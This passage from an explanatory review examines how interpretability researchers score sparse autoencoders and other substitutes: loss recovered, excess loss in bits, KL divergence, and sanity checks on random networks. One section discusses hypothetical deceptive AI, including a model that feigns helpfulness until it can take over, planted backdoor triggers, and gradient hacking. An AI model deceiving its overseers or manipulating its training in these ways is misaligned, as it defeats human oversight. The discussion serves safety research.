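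Fine-tuning removed 30% to 55% of the excess loss in the Gemma Scope experiment, which is the closest thing to a direct measurement of side effects. The true share due to side effects could be lower if fine-tuning also replaced lost information, or higher if the small matrices added in fine-tuning could not repair the whole mismatch.

### Memorised passages and other noise

Nanda also thought that a score of 99% might be impossible because he expected models to be "a big stack of boring heuristics" that interfere with one another in complicated ways, with small numerical errors on top. Dmitry Vaintrob argues more broadly in *Dmitry's Koan* that any realistic interpretation has to leave some things out as noise. Text is partly unpredictable, and the training text is only a sample of everything people might write. Training also starts from random weights, and a network can only approximate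 the functions it learns.

These sources of noise don't all add to the shortfall. A model's expected loss can be divided into two parts:

L = H + D

H is the uncertainty that would remain if one knew the true probabilities of the next token, and D is the KL divergence of the model's probabilities from the true ones. H is the same with or without the substitute, so it cancels out when L_orig is subtracted from L_sub:

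excess loss = D_sub − D_orig

The unpredictability of the text therefore cannot explain an excess loss, except through sampling error in a small test. Random quirks left over from training affect D, but on average they don't help the model predict new text, so leaving them out should not raise the loss unless another part of the model has adapted to them, like the head that cancels another head's output.

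Memorised passages are different because they do improve predictions. Vaintrob points out that networks seem to use only a fraction of their parameters for general rules, perhaps 10% in a typical model that recognises handwritten digits. The rest can store individual training examples, and storing each one lowers the training loss a little. Explaining which parameters store each example, and why it does not interfere with everything else, would be hopeless. Vaintrob concludes that a useful interpretation must be allowed to ignore behaviour that applies to only one or two examples.

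Testing on new text only partly solves the problem, since remembering a passage still helps when the test text contains it. Vaintrob imagines a quotation from obscure fan fiction that a few dozen fans have posted online. Copies will probably end up in both the training text and the test text, so a circuit that stores the quotation improves the test loss and technically counts as general. A sensible interpretation would include the fact that the model has stored some quotations of this sort, without describing each one.

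Vaintrob would like researchers to decide how general a behaviour must be before they need to explain it. Because generality is hard to measure, he suggests using precision on the test loss as a practical substitute. But loss depends on how often a behaviour helps and by how much, and these can be the same for a trivial behaviour and an important one. If a 50-token quotation appears once in a billion tokens, and remembering it lowers the loss by 3 nats on each of its tokens, leaving it out raises the average loss by 0.15 millionths of a nat. Leaving out the ability to recognise a rare but fatal drug interaction would raise the average loss by the same amount if that ability helped as much on as many tokens.

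Neither Vaintrob's essay nor the experiments on dark matter estimate how much of the excess loss comes from memorised passages. Vaintrob is right that nobody should have to explain every such passage, but a particular shortfall may consist of something else.

### A model that behaves well in every test

Some important behaviours may contribute nothing to the loss. *vojtakovarik's shortform* gives the extreme example of a misaligned superintelligence that acts like a helpful assistant except when it could take over the world. Ordinary test data contain no such situations, so the explanation "it behaves like a helpful assistant" predicts everything the system does in the data and scores 100%, but using the system would still be fatal.

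The example does not apply if people use the explanation in place of the system, because a substitute that always behaves like a helpful assistant is safe. When they use the system itself, vojtakovarik argues that the metric can rule out this kind of misalignment only if the explanation accounts for all the loss on every possible input, since nobody can tell in advance which inputs matter.

One reply was that researchers hope to use explanations to understand a model's internals and don't expect the percentage itself to warn them. A good account of this system's internals would include the part that checks whether it can take over. In a related approach, mechanistic anomaly detection, researchers use the explanation as a description of normal operation and raise an alarm when the model does something the explanation doesn't cover. They can do this without understanding the explanation.

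Another reply was that explaining a high share of the loss in terms humans can understand would be a real achievement, at least on tasks with no known good algorithm. vojtakovarik agreed and revised the original claim that the metric is not a good one, saying instead that it is not enough for guarantees.

The same discussion contains a stronger claim. If researchers explained 99.9% of a model's loss and used something like causal scrubbing to confirm that the explanation matched the model's internal workings, they would probably understand almost everything of interest that ordinary training had put there. In most stories about deceptive AI, the system thinks about whether to deceive on a fairly large share of inputs, so explaining 99.9% of the loss would probably require explaining enough of its central reasoning to reveal the deception.

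This claim depends on the check of internal workings, because "it behaves like a helpful assistant" gets a perfect score without describing any mechanisms. If the system considers taking over, decides against it and then answers normally, leaving that reasoning out of the explanation does not change the loss. A high-scoring explanation would reveal the reasoning only if the system also used the same machinery for its ordinary work, which is plausible for a general ability to plan but less plausible for a simple trigger that stays inactive until a particular input appears.

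The person who made the claim admitted several exceptions. The dangerous part could be in the unexplained 0.1%, or it could have entered the model by a route other than ordinary training. For example, someone could have planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour with a specific trigger, or the model could have manipulated its own training, which researchers call gradient hacking.

*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* argues that even an explanation covering 100% of a model could be an enormous program, with variables that people understand individually but interactions that nobody foresees, and that scheming could arise from those interactions. For this reason, one of the sceptics doubted that even successful interpretability research would ever make them consider deception more than ten times less likely. They thought it could be much easier to find strong evidence that a model is deceptive,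 for example by using knowledge of its internals to construct an input on which it tries to take over.

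## Can a substitute score well without being understood?

Any part of a language model is a perfect substitute for itself. An MLP's output, for example, is a sum of fixed directions, each multiplied by a neuron's activation, and an SAE's decoder computes the same kind of sum. A researcher who treats the neurons as the dictionary of features therefore gets an exact copy and a score of 100% but learns nothing, because the neurons are what needed explaining.

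The lookup table and the SAE with unlimited features mentioned earlier would also score 100%. Similarly, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a paper by researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire, points out that someone dividing up a model's weights could call the whole model a single component and declare the decomposition complete.

SAE researchers exclude these solutions by limiting the size of the dictionary and the number of features active at once. These limits make a high score harder to achieve, but the SAE may still achieve one with features that the model does not use.

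### Good copies from the wrong features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true components they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained four SAE designs, each with 3,200 features and about 20 active at a time, so their size and sparsity matched the data.

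Explained variance measures reconstruction on a scale where always guessing the average activation scores 0 and a perfect copy scores 1. When all the true features were equally common, three of the four designs reached about 0.67. Yet one of these three, BatchTopK, had learned directions close to only 3 of the 3,200 true features. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9% of them.

In a second version, the most common features appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK found 43% of the features and the others found only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. A design can miss most of the features and still explain this much variance because, at these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature appearances.

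Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so for real models the researchers compared ordinary SAEs with ones whose training was deliberately restricted. The frozen decoder control keeps the feature directions at their random starting values. The frozen encoder control does the same to the weights that determine what each feature responds to. The soft-frozen decoder control also starts with random feature directions but lets training change them, as long as each keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular).

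The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 160 features active at once. Probing accuracy measures how well a single feature can identify a concept, such as positive sentiment, and guessing would score 0.5. The editing score measures whether changing the features can make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the city's language.

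| SAE | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen features were also about as easy to describe as the fully trained ones. One language model wrote a description of each feature, and a second used the description to predict which passages would activate the feature. The second model was right 88% of the time for the soft-frozen SAE and 90% for the fully trained one.

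The paper's summary overstates the controls' reconstruction when it says they "match" trained SAEs. Trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 of the paper's comparisons, and did significantly better in about two thirds of the comparisons on probing and editing. Freezing the encoder or decoder made the language model's loss modestly worse, though the soft-frozen decoder came close to fully trained SAEs of an older design and sometimes beat them.

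The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. Its directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, but they can still turn by up to 37 degrees, which is enough to give them a similarity of 0.6 with a true feature. Two random directions in this space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Training may therefore have moved the soft-frozen directions a good part of the way towards meaningful ones, even though Korznikov and colleagues calculate that there is almost no chance that any of the 73,728 starting directions could turn far enough to match a given true feature.

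The SAE with a fully frozen decoder is a cleaner control, and it still explains 57% of the variance. The researchers suspect that its encoder learns to pick useful combinations from a very large random dictionary, but have not confirmed this. They use their results to criticize how the field evaluates SAEs, and leave open whether SAEs can find real features.

### Networks that have learned nothing

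Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained ordinary SAEs on the residual streams of randomised Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One set of models used the weights Pythia had before training. In another, they replaced each trained weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. A third did the same but kept the trained vectors that represent individual tokens.

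A language model described 100 features from each SAE, and the researchers tested whether the descriptions helped it recognise the tokens that activated those features. In many settings, the random models' features scored about as well as the trained models', and reconstruction quality was also similar. Features scored near chance only in a further control that gave every occurrence of a token a fresh random vector, which removed any consistent link between the activations and the text.

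An SAE can therefore accurately reconstruct the activations of a network that has learned nothing, and find describable features in them. Heap and colleagues suggest that the structure comes from the text. Each word or topic appears only occasionally, and a random network may preserve or even strengthen this pattern.

However, this experiment cannot test loss recovered. A random model predicts text very badly with or without the SAE, so ablation barely changes its loss and the score is meaningless. On a trained model, a high score does at least require the SAE to preserve information that the model uses to predict text.

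The standard scores did not capture one difference between the random and trained models' features. The random models' features tended to respond to one token or a few at every depth, while the trained models' features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. The trained and random models' scores were further apart in the smaller models, and Bricken and colleagues had found that automated descriptions distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that average scores are poor evidence that SAEs find more than a random network contains, not that SAEs find nothing more.

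### An audit of SAEBench

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined six of the measures in SAEBench, a benchmark he helped create. He used the reconstruction measures, which were not among the six, as a reference, and they did well. In one test, he trained four very similar kinds of SAE three times each and checked which scores could distinguish differences between the kinds from random variation between training runs. Only 7 of 34 scores could, and 4 of those 7 were reconstruction measures.

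Some of the other measures failed badly. Two of them test whether removing features removes a targeted concept, and their scores could fall as an SAE trained longer. On artificial data, one of the two ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

The audit therefore supports using reconstruction to compare SAEs, which is how defenders of loss recovered mostly use it. But the audit does not show that SAEs with better reconstruction have truer features. Chanin points out that a measure can be repeatable and separate SAEs clearly while measuring the wrong thing, so he checked the other measures against known features. He did not report the same check for reconstruction.

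*Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a case where the method with the better reconstruction also found truer features. It uses a language model built so that each MLP output is a sum of a few known vectors, one for each active neuron. The researchers trained an SAE to copy the MLP's output, and a transcoder, which has the same structure, to predict that output from the MLP's input. The transcoder's error was 3.8 times lower, and its directions were closer to the known vectors, with an average cosine similarity 53% higher. The comparison covers only two methods, and the transcoder had the advantage of seeing the MLP's input. Still, the result suggests that reconstruction can be informative about the features when the correct answer is itself sparse.

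### Putting the written account into the model

Even if an SAE had the right features, people would not fully understand the substitute. A researcher reads a description such as "Arabic script", but the model runs on the encoder, a large matrix of numbers, so the score depends on the encoder rather than the description.

The score for the copy-suppression head in GPT-2 small fell when researchers put more of their own account into the test. It was 77% when they limited the head to roughly the behaviour they had identified. An attention head selects which earlier words to use by comparing a vector called a query with a vector at each earlier position. When the researchers kept only the part of the query they believed mattered, the score fell to between 30% and 40%, which suggests they could explain what the head did much better than how it selected those words.

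One participant in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* guessed that replacing an induction head with a short program for strict induction would recover only 10% to 20% of the loss, relative to mean ablation. Another participant thought that was about right, given Redwood's results. The head apparently does much more than strict induction.

The most direct test of written explanations comes from Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*. They worked on one MLP in Pythia 160M, a small language model, and proceeded in four steps:

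1. They trained a transcoder with 32,768 features, 32 of them active at a time, to imitate the MLP.
2. A language model looked at passages that activated each feature and wrote a one-sentence description.
3. A second language model, Llama 3 8B, read each description and a passage of text, and predicted how active the feature would be on the last token.
4. The researchers passed these predictions through the transcoder's decoder and put the result back into Pythia.

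The loss rose about as much as it did when the output was replaced with zeros, so the descriptions recovered roughly 0% of the loss. A predictor that ignored the descriptions and always answered "inactive" would have done almost as well. An SAE on the residual stream of the same layer gave similar results.

Even this result depended on the real activations. Llama predicted far too much activity, so Paulo and Belrose adjusted its predictions for each feature to match how often and how strongly the feature was really active. Without the adjustment, Pythia did no better than a model that had barely begun training. With a more accurate adjustment, the descriptions did beat zeros. Paulo and Belrose expected that ten times as many test passages would have given this accuracy without special help, but 10,000 passages had already required 327 million predictions.

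The main difficulty is that almost all features are inactive on any given token. Using the descriptions, Llama recognised an inactive feature as inactive about 80% of the time. With 32,768 features, that means about 6,500 false alarms per token, when only 32 features are active. Even 99% accuracy on inactive features would produce about ten false alarms for every active feature.

EleutherAI, where both researchers worked, ran a related experiment on an SAE for Gemma 2 9B with about 131,000 features, of which around 50 are active at a time. Using descriptions of the features, the predicting model identified fewer than half of the active ones. It correctly ruled out 90% of the inactive ones, which still left 13,000 false alarms. When the researchers told the model which features were active and asked only how strongly, its answers correlated with the real strengths at 0.1 to 0.2.

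These experiments tested short, automatically written descriptions applied by a fairly small language model. More careful descriptions or a more capable model might score higher. The descriptions that failed could still be true. "Arabic script" can accurately describe a feature but be too vague to predict which of several similar features will be active on a particular word.

With the written descriptions in place, Pythia performed like a version of itself from 10% to 15% of the way through training. GPT-4 with its SAE performed like a model trained with roughly the same fraction of GPT-4's compute, yet the SAE scored 98.2% on loss recovered and the descriptions scored about 0%. Much of that gap probably comes from the baseline, since Paulo and Belrose zeroed only one MLP to set theirs.

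### Different algorithms, same output

Suppose a researcher claims that a component of a model sorts lists of numbers, and tests this by replacing the component with an ordinary sorting program. The loss stays the same. The claim passes this test, but the component could be using any of a dozen sorting algorithms. It might repeatedly swap neighbouring numbers that are in the wrong order, or sort each half of the list and merge the halves.

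Logicians call two procedures extensionally equivalent if they give the same output for every input. A test that compares only outputs cannot distinguish such procedures, so even a score of 100% does not establish which one the model uses. The same limit applies to causal scrubbing, which Redwood concedes permits a lookup table.

If the component sorts every possible list correctly, its algorithm may not matter to someone who only wants to predict its output. But researchers test it on a limited set of lists. The component might, for example, place each number by counting how many others are smaller. This works unless two numbers are equal, in which case both get the same place and one is lost. If the test lists contain no repeated numbers, the description "it sorts" scores 100%, and the researcher misses a failure that someone who knew the algorithm could have predicted.

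A researcher can make the claim more specific, for example by saying that the component first sorts each half. Causal scrubbing can test that because it can swap intermediate results as well as the final output. But the claim about each intermediate step still covers only its input and output, so the steps inside it remain untested. The researcher has to stop adding detail at some point, and the score doesn't show how detailed the explanation was.

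More specific claims also tend to score lower, as happened with the bracket checker and the copy-suppression head, so a researcher who wants a high percentage has a reason to keep the account vague. In the dialogue, one of the sceptics objected on these grounds to treating a small circuit as an explanation. Even if a few attention heads are enough to preserve a behaviour, someone still has to show that they do what the explanation claims. The participant who had proposed looking for such circuits agreed that an explanation must say what their parts and connections mean.

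### From one site to the whole model

Most scores also measure the effect of replacing a single site while the rest of the network runs as normal. The intact layers can make up for some of the substitute's errors, and they do much computation that the substitute does not explain.

Errors accumulate when researchers replace many layers at once. In the earlier example, a substitute with an excess loss of 0.13 nats recovered 98.8% of the loss. If 30 layers each had such a substitute and their excess losses added up, the model's loss would rise from 2.0 to 5.9 nats, which is worse than guessing from the previous word alone. The real total could be lower, because several substitutes may lose the same information, or higher, because each substitute after the first receives activations that the earlier ones have altered. Paulo and Belrose rewrote only one MLP because they expected rewriting all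 of them to make the model unusable.

Anthropic's 2025 work on circuit tracing used a replacement model in which cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to the output of several layers, substituted for all the MLPs at once. To trace how the model handled a particular prompt, the researchers kept the original model's attention patterns and added back the error at each layer and token, which is the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's. This version gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. It would therefore recover 100% of the loss there however poor the transcoders were, because the error terms contain whatever the transcoders leave unexplained.

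The subcomponents in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* cover all the weights of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter model, except for the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and back. Goodfire's method estimates how important each subcomponent is for each token. About 10,000 subcomponents ended up in use, of which an estimated 205 on average were needed for a given token.

The loss then depends on what happens to the supposedly unneeded subcomponents. The table gives the excess loss, the share of training compute recovered, and what the loss-recovered score would be if zero ablation gave a loss of 13 nats.

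| Treatment of subcomponents | Excess loss (nats) | Compute recovered | Illustrative loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| All left on | 0.01 | 82% | 99.9% |
| Turned down at random, less important ones by more | 0.13 | 27% | 98.7% |
| Each turned down to its estimated importance | 0.28 | 9% | 97.3% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 left on | 0.31 | 8% | 97.0% |

In the last row, the model must run on the parts the method selected. From the first row to the last, the illustrative score falls by only three points, while the compute recovered falls by a factor of ten.

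The researchers also tested a stricter claim, that if a subcomponent does not matter for a token, turning it down should be harmless in any combination with the other unimportant ones. Turning them all down together can hide a mistake. If two subcomponents have strong effects that cancel out, removing both changes nothing, so both look unimportant, even though removing either one alone changes the output.

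This stricter requirement also guards against something like a lookup table. A method could create a separate subcomponent for every example in the data and mark only one as important each time. The model would work well with only that one switched on. If the others were really unimportant, leaving some of them partly on would do no harm, but their contributions would add up to the wrong output.

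The researchers looked for such failures with an adversary, an optimisation procedure that adjusts the supposedly unimportant subcomponents to change the model's predictions as much as possible. After 20 steps, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 nats, and the model's text still made some sense. The divergence rose to 3.8 nats after 80 steps and 40 nats after 320. For comparison, a uniform guess over the model's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens would diverge from the original predictions by at most 10.8 nats.

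The decomposition withstands a weak adversary but not a strong one. Goodfire's researchers say that complete resistance would not necessarily be desirable, and they leave open how much resistance an explanation needs. Their objection is reasonable, since an adversary that can adjust thousands of parts at once may find combinations unrelated to how the model normally works. Even so, the test exposed a weakness that the ordinary loss does not reveal.

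Goodfire also used its account to edit the weights involved in predicting emoticons, and the model's behaviour changed as intended. A reconstruction score cannot provide this kind of evidence of understanding, although the edit involved only one small behaviour.

### What a readable explanation would be worth

Nobody knows how to write a program by hand that predicts text as well as a modern language model. One reply in the discussion of vojtakovarik's example is that a high score from an explanation people can read would therefore be a real achievement, because it would give them a method they could follow for that task.

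The argument is sound, but it applies only if the readable explanation alone produces the score. The score's margin over simple readable methods also matters. Against the illustrative zero-ablation baseline of 13 nats, guessing from only the previous word already scores 73%. The SAE scores above 90% fail the first condition because they depend on the encoder. When Paulo and Belrose used the written descriptions instead, the score was close to zero.

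One of the sceptics in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* suggested results that would be impressive even without explaining 99% of a model. Besides the programming test described earlier, he proposed explaining the components of GPT-2 medium so well that replacing all of them would leave a model as good as GPT-2 small. He was also interested in a much more intensive version of the written-description test, in which people would write the best English explanations they could for randomly chosen SAE features and then measure how much training compute those explanations were worth.

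A commenter on the dialogue argued that a high score can be useful before anyone understands the substitute. If a small set of variables almost completely determines what a later part of the model does, researchers can rule out other influences and look for the mechanism among those variables. The commenter thought this would need a precision of about 99%, or sometimes much higher. Researchers would have to measure the percentage against a demanding baseline, though, because GPT-4's SAE came close to 99% against zero ablation and still left out information that they could not safely ignore.

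## What does reporting the damage in bits per token add?

Researchers can avoid choosing a baseline by reporting the excess loss itself, which involves no ablation. In bits, the excess loss is the extra space the text would take up if someone compressed it with the damaged model instead of the original.

### Extra bits in a compressed text

Any model that predicts text can also compress it. The sender and the receiver both run the model, so the sender only has to transmit enough information to pick out the actual next token from the model's predictions. Likely tokens get shorter codes than unlikely ones. The ideal code length for a token with probability p is −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of one half and about 10 bits for 1 in 1,000. The average code length per token is the model's loss in bits.

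The earlier substitute raises a model's loss from 2.0 to 2.13 nats. Dividing the increase of 0.13 nats by ln 2, or 0.693, gives 0.19 bits per token. The table also shows perplexity, which is e raised to the loss in nats. It is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.

| Model | Loss (nats) | Loss (bits) | Bits for 1,000 tokens | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
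| Intact | 2.00 | 2.89 | 2,885 | 7.4 |
| With the substitute | 2.13 | 3.07 | 3,073 | 8.4 |
| With zero ablation | 13 | 18.8 | 18,755 | 442,000 |

The substitute adds about 190 bits per 1,000 tokens, which makes the compressed text 6.5% longer and multiplies perplexity by 1.14. Its score of 98.8% comes from comparing those 190 bits with the 15,870 that zero ablation adds. But nobody would compress text with the ablated model, because it needs more space than listing each token's number in a vocabulary of 50,000.

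### Models with different tokenizers

Bits per byte make it possible to compare models with different tokenizers, by spreading the total over the length of the text itself:

bits per byte = total loss in nats / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

Suppose substitutes in two models each increase the loss by 0.13 nats per token on the same million bytes of text. One model divides the text into 250,000 tokens and the other into 312,500. The first substitute adds 46,900 bits in total, or 0.047 per byte, and the second adds 58,600 bits, or 0.059 per byte. The second does 25% more damage on the same text, although the per-token figures are identical.

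### Three losses instead of one percentage

When a paper reports L_orig, L_sub and L_base, readers can calculate the score and the excess loss themselves, switch to another baseline, or estimate a compute equivalent. For one SAE on an MLP in Pythia-2.8B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues list these losses as 1.9698, 1.9802 and 2.046 nats, which give a score of 86.4% and an excess loss of 0.0104 nats, or 0.015 bits, per token.

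One argument for the percentage is that raw losses vary a lot from one batch of text to the next. Subtracting L_orig from L_sub removes much of this variation, because both losses come from the same tokens. The losses do need more than one decimal place, though, because those of the intact Pythia model and the one with the SAE both round to 2.0.

Many papers also report explained variance, which has a similar problem to loss recovered because it also has a divisor. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* describes models in which a few enormous activation values put nearly all the variance along a single direction. An SAE that reconstructs this direction well scores close to 100%, even if it reconstructs the rest poorly. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

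When the researchers handled the dominant direction separately, the error outside it fell by about a third. That would raise the explained variance only from 99.96% to about 99.98%, but the same change reduced the excess loss by up to 44% across the affected models.

### What published collections of SAEs report

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) used excess loss, which they called delta LM loss, as their primary measure of fidelity in *Gemma Scope*. They measured it on 2,048 passages of 1,024 tokens. It was consistently higher for SAEs on the residual stream than for those on MLP or attention outputs, although all three left a similar share of the variance unexplained. Their explanation is that each MLP or attention block adds only a small part of the residual stream, so even a large error in one block's output is a small error in the stream as a whole.

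Gemma Scope presents these values as curves. The older Gemma-7B results, which give exact losses, show the same order at layer 20:

| Site in Gemma-7B, layer 20 | Loss recovered | Excess bits per token | Excess bits over 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 89.5% | 0.004 | 4 |
| MLP output | 90.3% | 0.020 | 20 |
| Residual stream (gated SAE) | 98.6% | 0.35 | 350 |

The SAE with the best score does by far the most damage. But a low excess loss doesn't show that an SAE is good, either. Replacing this attention output with zeros adds only about 0.04 bits per token, so even a substitute that carried no information would do much less damage here than the SAE does on the residual stream. Excess loss measures the damage a substitute does, but readers also need L_base to see how much damage was possible at that site.

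Later SAE collections have mostly kept excess loss as a metric. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) used it with explained variance and the number of active features to evaluate 256 SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) used excess loss and unexplained variance as its primary measures for the Gemma 3 models, and again found the highest excess loss in the residual stream.

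*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also reports excess loss, for SAEs on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, but the sites rank differently by damage. In Qwen3-1.7B, SAEs on attention outputs did the most damage. The researchers suggest that attention outputs depend more on context, so errors in them matter more. The attention sites also differ, because these SAEs copy the attention output after its final linear step, while Gemma Scope's copy it before that step.

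Not every paper reports the damage this way. In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team released SAEs for seven models. Its training section lists each dictionary's size and number of active features but no losses, and most of the paper is about practical uses such as steering a model's output. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still reports loss recovered, with scores such as 98.2% and 99.7%.

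### Plotting the shortfall

In one of that paper's comparisons, a hundredfold increase in training data raises the score from 99.5% to 99.7%. The two scores would look almost identical on a graph running from 0% to 100%, but the shortfall drops from 0.5% to 0.3%, so the SAE trained on more data does about 40% less damage. The scores are rounded, so the true reduction could be anywhere from 22% to 55%.

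*How to Better Report Sparse Autoencoder Performance* proposes plotting the shortfall instead of the score. The post calls it the performance hit and measures it against mean ablation:

performance hit = (L_sub − L_orig) / (L_mean − L_orig)

Plotting the damage in bits per token against sparsity lets us measure how many times better one design is than another. In the post's example, which uses borrowed data, gated SAEs are about 2.7 times better than the older design.

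The post also suggests fitting the performance hit with a Hill curve, a formula from biology that starts at zero and levels off at 1. The hit should follow this shape because it is near zero when many features are active and approaches 1 when almost none are. The post acknowledges that simpler curves fit some of the data about as well.

One commenter plots the logarithm of the excess loss, which requires no ablation. The post's author found it odd to take the logarithm of a loss that is already a logarithm, but the commenter replied that this is routine in research on scaling laws.

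### Excess loss and KL divergence

KL divergence also needs no baseline, and researchers sometimes treat it as equivalent to excess loss. The two are closely related. At one position in a text, let p be the true probabilities of the next token, q the intact model's probabilities, and r the probabilities with the substitute in place. Summing over all possible tokens,

expected excess loss = Σ p log(q/r)

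KL divergence = Σ q log(q/r)

The formulas differ only in how they weight each token. Excess loss is the number of extra bits needed to encode the tokens that people wrote. KL divergence is the number of extra bits needed to encode tokens sampled from the intact model. The two are equal if the intact model's probabilities are exactly right, but otherwise they can differ considerably, as in these two invented cases.

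| Intact model | With the substitute | What really comes next | Excess loss (bits) | KL divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 80%, B 20% | A 50%, B 50% | A and B equally often | −0.32 | 0.28 |
| A 60%, B 30%, C 10% | A 60%, B 10%, C 30% | Always A | 0 | 0.32 |

A substitute can lower the loss if it happens to correct the intact model's overconfidence. It can also change which wrong answer the model gives the most probability, without affecting the loss. KL divergence counts both changes as damage and can never be negative.

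Excess loss sometimes falls below zero. When Lieberum and colleagues inserted SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B into the chat version, the loss on users' prompts sometimes fell. They explain that chat training teaches a model to write good replies but not to predict what users will type, so the intact chat model has room to improve on prompts.

On the chat model's replies, these SAEs raised the loss almost as little as SAEs trained for the chat model, but they reconstructed the activations less accurately. Lieberum and colleagues speculate that chat training adds some features that have little effect on next-token prediction. If so, a substitute could lose those features without adding many bits per token to the loss.

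On ordinary text, the two measures tend to move together. Gao and colleagues found that each followed a power law in the reconstruction error when they varied the size of the SAE and kept its sparsity fixed. McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned a few of their SAEs to reduce KL divergence along with the reconstruction error, so that the features would matter for the model's predictions.

Researchers disagree about whether a substitute should match all the model's probabilities. Wes Gurnee, who used KL divergence to compare SAE errors with random ones, argued that a faithful reconstruction should preserve all of them, while loss depends only on the probability of the token that came next. A commenter replied, much as Redwood had argued, that some of the differences may be noise. The commenter thought that if the intact model gives the right token a much higher probability than the damaged one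 does, the difference probably reflects something interesting, but was less sure about differences among wrong tokens. Still, the commenter was torn, because researchers may also want to explain why a model is confidently wrong.

The reply in favour of KL divergence was that it largely ignores changes to tokens to which the intact model gave low probability. If a token's probability falls from one in a million to one in a billion, it contributes about 0.00001 bits to the sum. This makes KL divergence a reasonable compromise between measuring one token and giving every token equal weight, though researchers still need to know how large a divergence noise alone would produce. Both measures use the same two runs of the model, so a paper can easily report both.

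### The same damage in a stronger model

Neither measure solves the earlier problem that equal damage to predictions is worse for a stronger model. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* lists excess losses next to each model's own loss. GPT-2 has a loss of 3.96 nats and Gemma-2-9B has 2.88, and SAEs raise both by about 0.08 nats, or 0.12 bits per token. That increase probably undoes more of what training achieved in Gemma-2-9B, the stronger model.

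Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, uses a thought experiment to argue that a low KL divergence can also overstate how much of a model is understood. Destroying 95% of GPT-2's circuits might change its predictions a lot. The same damage to GPT-4 might have a much smaller effect, because the remaining 5% could be enough to get most common cases roughly right.

The quantization model described earlier gives some support for this. With the same estimate of α, losing the rarest 95% of skills adds 56% as much loss to a model with a billion skills as to one with a million. Bushnaq expects a difference in this direction, but it is less than a factor of two for a model with a thousand times as many skills. It also depends on the common skills surviving, because destroying 95% of the skills at random would remove most of the common ones too, and either model's predictions would get much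 worse.

### Bits of optimization

Ryan Greenblatt uses "bits" in a different sense when he describes what ambitious success in interpretability would look like. Researchers would divide a model into parts, choose one at random, and almost always be able to understand it well enough to account for 90% of the "bits of optimization" applied to it. The remaining 10% should not be predictably more or less important per bit than the 90% they understood.

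Bits of optimization measure how much work training did to shape the model, whereas bits of excess loss measure how much worse its predictions become. Greenblatt takes the 90% to mean roughly that the understanding should be good enough to build an AI that works as well as the original would have with 90% of its training compute. He expects this standard to correspond to a loss-recovered score well above 99%.

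The earlier Chinchilla example gives a similar result. For that model, a substitute with a compute equivalent of 90% has an excess loss of only 0.005 nats per token. That is about 7 extra bits over 1,000 tokens, compared with 190 for the substitute that scored 98.8%. With zero ablation at 13 nats as the baseline, a substitute would have to score 99.95% to reach that compute equivalent.

Greenblatt illustrates the gap between the two scales with research on curve detectors, neurons in an image-recognition network that respond to curved lines. He says this work explained about 50% of the loss, but probably well under 10% of the bits, because each further improvement in loss takes much more training than the last. He gives no calculation, and the scaling laws for language models don't apply directly to an image network. But in the Chinchilla example, a score of 50% would correspond to less than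 a millionth of the training compute, even with word frequencies as the baseline.

He also estimates that human concepts could make such an explanation at most about 1,000 times shorter than the model itself, so explaining a trillion-parameter model would take at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages.

Nobody has directly measured what share of the bits of optimization an explanation accounts for. Compute equivalents come closest, but a substitute can have a high compute equivalent even if nobody understands it. Greenblatt's 90%, by contrast, would require people to understand almost any part they picked.

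## How can the damage be broken down by token and by behaviour?

Excess loss is still an average over tokens, so it doesn't show which tokens the model predicts worse. Researchers can find these by measuring the excess loss on each token. They can also test the model on tasks while the substitute is in place to see which abilities are affected.

### A report for each token

The two runs used to calculate the excess loss already produce most of the data for a more detailed report. The researcher only has to save each token's loss before averaging.

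1. Run the intact model and the model with the substitute on the same text, and save both losses for every token.
2. Subtract the first loss from the second to get each token's excess loss, which can be negative.
3. Plot the distribution of these differences, with a logarithmic scale for the number of tokens so that rare large values stay visible.
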